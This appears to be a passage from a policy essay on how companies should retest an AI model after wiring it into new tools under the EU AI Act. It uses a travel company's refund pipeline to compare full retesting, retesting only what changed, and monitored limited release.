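The developer knows how it trained and tested the model and where the model tends to go wrong. The travel company knows what its payment tool can do and that it has removed the clerks. Choosing the right tests requires both kinds of information.

The rules only partly bring the two together. Under the Code, a developer reports its assumptions to the AI Office, but it has to publish only a summary, and only where needed to deal with systemic risks. The amended Article 25 is more useful to a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, because the original provider must tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. But a provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The travel company would have no right to this information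 or access anyway, because refunds are not a high-risk use.

The developer may not learn of changes to its system. Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a company to tell a system's original provider when it modifies the system. A developer that serves many customers over the internet may also be unable to monitor what they all build.

The company that changes a system usually pays for the new tests, which is fair, since it chose the change and expects to profit from it. However, if it skips them, others may bear some of the losses. If the model wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses the money, and the company may even gain. A company that counts only its own losses would therefore test too little for wrong refusals.

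Developers could not solve the problem by testing every possible pipeline in advance. Only 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether the model can send email or whether a person approves payments, produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible pipelines. Testing each one 3,000 times would take about 3.1 billion runs, and developers would have to repeat the tests for their next model.

Testers need far fewer pipelines if they only want to try every pair of settings together. For 20 yes-or-no choices, eight well-chosen pipelines are enough. Testing these could reveal many unexpected interactions, but it could miss any that require three settings at once, such as the one behind the office assistant's data leak.

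### Three ways to reassess

| Approach | Cost in the refund example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full retesting | All the original tests and the four new ones | Conditions that nobody thought to test |
| Retesting only what changed | The four new tests | Effects on parts that seemed unaffected |
| Limited release with monitoring | Some real errors, and staff to look for them | Rare failures, and errors that nobody notices |

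Full retesting is the safest choice if a mistake could kill somebody or could not be undone. But it is slow, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. It can also give false confidence if none of the old tests covers the source of the danger. For example, the travel company could rerun its entire original assessment and learn nothing about the payment tool.

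Under EU rules, manufacturers are generally expected to retest only what has changed. According to Schnurr, the Commission's guide to product law allows a manufacturer to skip tests of anything a modification does not affect. But it is difficult to know what a modification affects. The technicians who rewired Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors did not repeat the leg deployment test. Small changes can also add up, so Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a major one, though this would add to companies' costs.

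In a limited release, the company lets the new pipeline handle a small share of real cases first. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, because the input comes from real customers. Samwald and colleagues list gradual access among their examples of safety measures. But a small release is unlikely to reveal rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 cases, a release covering 10,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. The AI Act also regulates real-world tests of high-risk systems. Schnurr lists a testing plan, registration and participants' informed consent among the requirements.

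Limited release suits refunds better than medicine, because a company can usually correct a wrong refund. The travel company should still run the four new tests first, since it would be careless to let customers discover that the payment tool pays twice. It could then let the model handle 1% of cases (10,000 a year), with a low limit on each payment.

Complaints would not be enough to monitor this release, because customers who are overpaid rarely complain. Clerks could check all 10,000 decisions after payment, at a minute each, for about £2,500. At the old error rate, the model should make about ten mistakes, and the chance of 20 or more would be less than one in 200. If it did make 20 or more, the company should stop and find out why before giving the model more cases.
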